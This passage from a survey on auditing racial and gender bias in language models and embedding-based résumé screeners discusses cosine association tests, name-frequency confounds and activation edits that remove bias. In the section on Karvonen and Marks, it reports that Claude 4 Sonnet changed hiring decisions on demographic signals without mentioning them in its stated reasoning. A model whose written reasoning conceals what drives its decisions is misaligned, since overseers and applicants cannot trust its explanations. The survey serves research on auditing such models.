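The chatbot study has the most realistic requests and the most open list of differences, but it still uses only two genders and four races. It includes Hispanic people but no Middle Eastern group, while the story study by Pan and colleagues, which also uses four races, does the reverse. Neither study could find a bias against a caste or a regional minority, because neither includes those groups.

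An auditor could try to find both the groups and the differences without listing either in advance. They could replay the same requests under several hundred names, record the features of the answers for each name, and cluster the names that receive similar answers. This would take many answers per name because the differences are small. Clustering might also merge important groups, as it largely did with Black women and Black men in *SODAPOP*, so the auditor would still need to compare such groups directly.

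## Checking whether what the geometry shows affects what the model does

An auditor who finds a biased association in a model's vectors does not yet know whether it affects decisions, such as who gets a job interview. In some recruitment systems it affects them directly, because the program selects applicants by ranking them on cosine similarity. In a chatbot that answers "yes" or "no", the vectors pass through dozens of layers before an answer appears, and later training may have weakened their effect. Researchers who study chatbots either check whether biased vectors correlate with biased answers, or change the vectors and see whether the answers change.

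### When the similarity score is the decision

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three embedding models as résumé screeners. Developers had adapted all three from the language model Mistral 7B for tasks such as search. The test used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and had four steps:

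1. Add a name to the top of each résumé. The first name signals race and gender, and the surname is always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each résumé and each job description.
3. For each job description, select the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity.
4. Test whether the groups are equally represented among those selected.

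Résumés from the right occupation had a cosine similarity only 0.044 higher, on average, than résumés from other occupations. A name that shifts a résumé's vector slightly could therefore move the applicant past others with similar qualifications in the ranking.

Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests of each comparison. White names were significantly ahead of Black names in 85.1% of tests and behind in 8.6%. Men's names were ahead of women's in 51.9% and behind in 11.1%. The table gives the number of tests for pairs of intersectional groups.

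| Groups compared | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Someone auditing gender alone would have concluded that these models favour men, yet women's names were favoured more often than men's among both Black and White applicants. These results can all be correct because each comparison took its top 10% from a different pool and so had a different cut-off score. The counts also don't measure the size of each gap. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the intersectional biases are more than the sum of race and gender biases. The counts give some support to this, since gender mattered more often among Black names, but a test for an interaction needs selection rates for all four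 groups from the same pool.

The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are. For secondary school teachers, the race test combined each of 20 résumés with 80 names, producing 1,600 documents, many of them identical except for the name. Only 20 names represented each intersectional group, and a different 20 might have produced different results.

### Common names and rare ones

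The result for race depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they replaced these with White names about as frequent as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

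Names with realistic frequencies come closer to showing what applicants would experience, since rejection harms a Black applicant with a rare name even if the rarity caused it. Names of equal frequency are better for isolating the effect of race. An auditor can't attribute all 27 results in the first row of the table to race, because the White men's names were also more common. The comparison between Black women and Black men is more reliable, because those two sets of names had similar frequencies.

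Some of the names also have other meanings. The White women's names included "May" and "Hope", and the equal-frequency set added "Virginia". Swinger and colleagues had filtered out such names because the names' vectors mostly reflect something other than a person.

Document length also affected the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender gap rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase came from tests that favoured women. Short artificial texts can therefore exaggerate a bias or change its direction.

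### Later tests of recruitment embeddings

These three embedding models date from 2024 or earlier, and later work has focused on gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* found that all nine models it tested contained substantial information about gender, some of which remained after the researchers removed gendered words from the biographies. They trained a scoring program and penalised it whenever a second program could guess gender from its internal values. This consistently improved fairness on the original biographies, but the benefit depended on the embedding model when gendered words were removed.

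*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. Yadav measured the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions and treated a higher average as less bias. A first analysis compared two models using up to 290 million pairs of biographies. It treated the pairs as independent, although each biography appeared in thousands of them, and so gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046. The corrected analysis compared the models' averages across the 28 professions.

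Further training a model to reproduce another model's outputs still lowered the average cosine from 0.776 to 0.599. But when Yadav re-centred the vectors or removed their largest shared components, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. If the training spread all the vectors apart, so that the average cosine between two men in the same profession also fell from 0.78 to 0.60, the measured bias would increase even though women were no further from men than men were from each other. Comparing the cosine between men and women with the cosine within each gender would reveal this problem.

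### Large effect sizes from small differences

Name frequency can also mislead an auditor who uses the association test. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) repeats the tests of Caliskan and colleagues on GloVe and reports the average cosines behind each effect size. In the table, "first" and "second" refer to the order in the left column.

| Comparison | Effect size | First, pleasant words | First, unpleasant words | Second, pleasant words | Second, unpleasant words |
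|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons | 1.53 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.21 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| White and Black names | 1.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

All three effect sizes are large, but only weapons are closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. Old people's names are closer to pleasant words, though less so than young people's. The Black names are close to neither list, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training text containing those names. The embedding represents Black names less well than White ones, which is an inequality but not an association between Black people and unpleasantness. More text about Black people might reduce this inequality.

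To tell these cases apart, Wolfe and colleagues add a test for each group on its own:

d = (average u over pleasant words − average u over unpleasant words) / standard deviation of u over both lists

where u is a word's average cosine with the group's names. The result was 1.12 for the White names, which is significant, and 0.63 for the Black names, which is not.

Cosine similarity can also fail for a whole model, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, whose vectors nearly all point the same way. Wolfe and colleagues found no significant difference in pleasantness between flowers and insects in that model, so an auditor who also finds none between Black and White names learns very little. An auditor can easily check whether the method works for a given model by running the flower and insect test first.

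When differences are tiny, a small change in wording can reverse the sign of a result. Wolfe and colleagues compared photographs with single words in CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text, and found an effect size of 1.05 in favour of White people. Adding "a picture that brings to mind" before each word changed it to −1.20, in favour of Black people. Both results were significant, although the average cosines changed by only about 0.01.

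### Whether biased vectors predict biased answers

Even a sound measurement of the vectors may not predict what a system does with them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using word2vec and fastText embeddings in English and Spanish. They built the embeddings into systems that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. They made the embeddings more or less biased by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving chosen words closer together or further apart. After each change, they measured both the association test's effect size and the gap in the system's errors between groups.

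Across hundreds of trained models, association scores did not reliably correlate with the fairness of the product. The two measures had a moderate positive correlation in a handful of settings, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one. Where the correlation is negative, a developer who improves the association score can make the product less fair.

The Spanish experiments revealed another source of false results. An existing Spanish version of the test used literal translations, and nearly all of its nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test would have measured grammatical gender along with stereotypes, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite the word lists.

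Their embeddings had one fixed vector per word, and each system also learned from its own training data, which may have overridden what was in the vectors. Results for later models are mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarizes some studies that found a weak link or none when developers trained a model further for a task, and others that found a stronger link when developers only prompted the model or had it write summaries.

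### Gender in the vectors of first names

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* examined this link in four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers located gender inside each model as follows:

1. Take nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and collect 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word.
2. Swap each word for its partner to double the number of sentences, and average the word's vectors over all of them.
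3. Use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the two words in a pair differ most.
4. Insert a first name into a fixed set of sentences, average its vectors, and take the dot product with that direction.

The resulting scores for 470 names were strongly correlated with the share of women among people with each name. The scores also changed with context. After a sentence described someone as a nurse, the score for that person's name became more feminine, and the model became more likely to call the person female. The scores changed most for names used by both men and women.

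The researchers then took 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, inserted each of the 470 names, and asked the models for the person's occupation, which took 3,553,200 prompts per model. Llama 3.1 8B recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names (a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy and the share of people with that name who are women) and pastors more often when they had masculine ones (−0.55). It classified the person in one biography as a dietitian when the name was Bonnie and as a personal trainer when it was Hunter.

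To see whether the vectors could have revealed such biases, the researchers calculated, for each occupation, how closely a name's femininity score tracked the probability the model gave to the right answer. The rank correlation between this measure and the bias in the model's accuracy was moderate to strong, at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral 7B. But the measure missed biases for occupations such as nurse and journalist, and wrongly indicated bias for physician and accountant. It also depends on the model's answer probabilities, so it is partly a measure of behaviour. A measure based on the vectors alone might do worse.

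### Associations that current models don't act on

Newer chat models can associate a name with high status and still treat it like any other name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with elite, common and rare Chilean surnames. It included rare surnames to separate status from unfamiliarity. The study measured associations through prompts instead of geometry. Given only a surname, each model divided 100 points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Gemini put 62 more points on high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, and seven of the eight models showed a significant difference in this direction.

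The models also scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the surname. In five models, the difference between elite and common surnames was within a tenth of a standard deviation, which Abdullah X had defined in advance as practically equal. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at 0.20 with the gap in decisions.

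That correlation is weak evidence by itself. With eight models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and nearly every decision gap is close to zero, which leaves little variation to predict. The near-zero gaps are stronger evidence than the correlation. The main decisions came with explicit weights for each kind of evidence, which left little room for a surname to affect the outcome, but a version without the weights also showed no elite advantage that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

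*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a similar mismatch with an internal measure. The models' internal scores for a user's expertise changed with the user's race and gender, while the measured outputs largely did not. It concludes that behavioural tests underestimate the associations a model contains. An association that never changes an answer harms nobody in that task, but it is a reason to test other tasks and settings.

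*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering could reduce bias on prompted association tests by up to 91%. The same model can therefore be much more or less biased depending on whether it reasons first, even though this setting leaves its initial name vectors unchanged.

### Changing the vectors and watching the decision

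A correlation can't show that a model uses the information about race in its vectors. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a model uses this information by changing the vectors while the model screened résumés.

They first needed a setting in which the models made biased decisions. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, their four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. With such details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed gaps, and the largest in any model was 12 points. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White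 ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

The results were hard to predict from the prompt. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning didn't help detect it. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, without mentioning race or gender in its reasoning.

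The gaps are in the same direction as those Gao and colleagues found for chat models from 2024 onwards, but larger. Wilson and Caliskan's main result for embedding models was in the opposite direction, so an auditor can't assume that a chat model shares an embedding model's biases, even on the same task.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations, the vectors that a model calculates at each layer:

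1. Run the model on artificial decision scenarios that vary the person's race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along each direction.
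4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation to the midpoint:

v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b) u

The sum runs over the two directions. In a two-dimensional example with race only, the race direction is (1, 0) and the groups' averages along it are 2 and 4, so the midpoint is 3. The edit changes an activation of (4.5, 7) to (3, 7). The first coordinate no longer distinguishes the groups, and the second, which might represent work experience, stays the same.

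Applying the edit at every layer reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and typically to under 1 point. The edit requires access to a model's internal values, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit had not simply made the models accept or reject everyone.

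The edit also worked when race could only be inferred from the résumé. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap using directions calculated from the artificial scenarios.

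This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the résumé, the job and the instructions all stay the same. A link between name vectors and predicted occupations might be due to age or name frequency. Here, changing one component of the activations removes most of the gap, so the model must have been using something in that component. That component may encode more than race, since names and colleges also suggest class. An auditor could check how specific the effect is by moving the activations the same distance along random directions. If the effect is specific, the gap should remain.

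### What two fixed directions can miss

The directions come from labels chosen beforehand, in this case Black or White and male or female. The method therefore brings back the fixed categories that an unsupervised search is meant to avoid, and it can't find a direction for any other group without examples of that group. An auditor could build a direction from clusters of names found by an unsupervised search, then check whether removing that direction changes any of the model's decisions.

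A single direction may also be too simple to represent race or ethnicity. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race and ethnicity was spread across many internal features, and that different models emphasised different aspects, such as geography, language or history.

Combinations of attributes pose a further problem. Suppose one coordinate of the activations has these average values:

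| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| White | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Both races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the groups are equal in size, this coordinate has the same average for Black and White people, and the same average for women and men. Neither the race direction nor the gender direction includes it, so the edit doesn't change it. A model that rejected everyone with a positive value would still reject Black women and White men after the edit.

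The two edits can also interfere with each other. If the race and gender directions have a cosine of c, a person's position along the race direction after the edit is

race midpoint − c × (original gender position − gender midpoint)

With c = 0.3, someone who started 2 units to the female side of the gender midpoint ends up 0.6 units from the racial midpoint, and someone who started 2 units to the male side ends up 0.6 units from it in the opposite direction. This shift doesn't occur only when the two directions are at right angles. Karvonen and Marks name intersectional bias as a subject for future research, so an auditor who uses their edit should test all four groups afterwards.

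### When reducing one bias makes another worse

An edit aimed at one attribute can also affect others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four methods of reducing bias on ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two methods removed a bias direction from the activations, one changed the model's weights, and one added an instruction to the prompt. Each experiment targeted one of four kinds of bias (race, gender, religion or profession) and then tested the model for all four.

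Only 20.6% of the 160 experiments significantly improved the score on the attribute they targeted, while 31.5% of the scores on other attributes became significantly worse. For example, targeting race lowered the average score for profession by 3.20 points.

A worse score doesn't always mean more bias, however, because the score combines bias with the ability to recognise a sensible sentence:

score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

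L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 75, the score falls to 67.5, although the model has become less biased. Most of the ten models lost some general ability, so some of the reported harm is that loss. Chand and colleagues also found many cases in which the preference for stereotypes itself increased on an attribute the edit had not targeted.

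Their measure of religious bias is unreliable because it uses only 78 examples, so changing one answer moves S by 1.3 points. The results also may not apply directly to Karvonen and Marks's edit, because Chand and colleagues removed the bias direction completely instead of moving activations to a midpoint. Karvonen and Marks had found that complete removal badly damaged one family of models. Still, an auditor who recommends an edit for race and gender should check how it affects bias related to age, religion and any other attribute that matters in the task.

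### From a pattern to a finding

An auditor can combine the two kinds of evidence as follows:

1. *Find a pattern in the vectors.* Confirm that the method detects an obvious association, such as flowers with pleasant words. Publish the average cosines, and repeat the test with names of similar frequency.
2. *Write counterfactual prompts for the real task.* Use realistic documents and the full instructions that the system receives. Use more than one signal of group membership, since names and dialect can give opposite results.
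3. *Include a version without any signal.* In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a Gemini model rated one résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name at all. Comparing only the named versions would have hidden this.
4. *Edit the vectors if the model is open.* Repeat the task and see whether the gap shrinks, then test other groups for side effects.
5. *Report both results, even if they disagree.*

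| Pattern in the vectors | Gap in the task | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A difference in treatment, with the association as a possible cause |
| Yes | No | An association with no detected effect on this task, and the smallest gap the test could have detected |
| No | Yes | A difference in treatment that the search of the vectors missed |
| No | No | No bias found in these groups with these tests |

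A model's place in this table can change with the prompt. Karvonen and Marks could find a race direction in Mistral Small regardless of the employer's instructions. However, the model would have belonged in the second row with simple prompts and in the first with Meta's company description.
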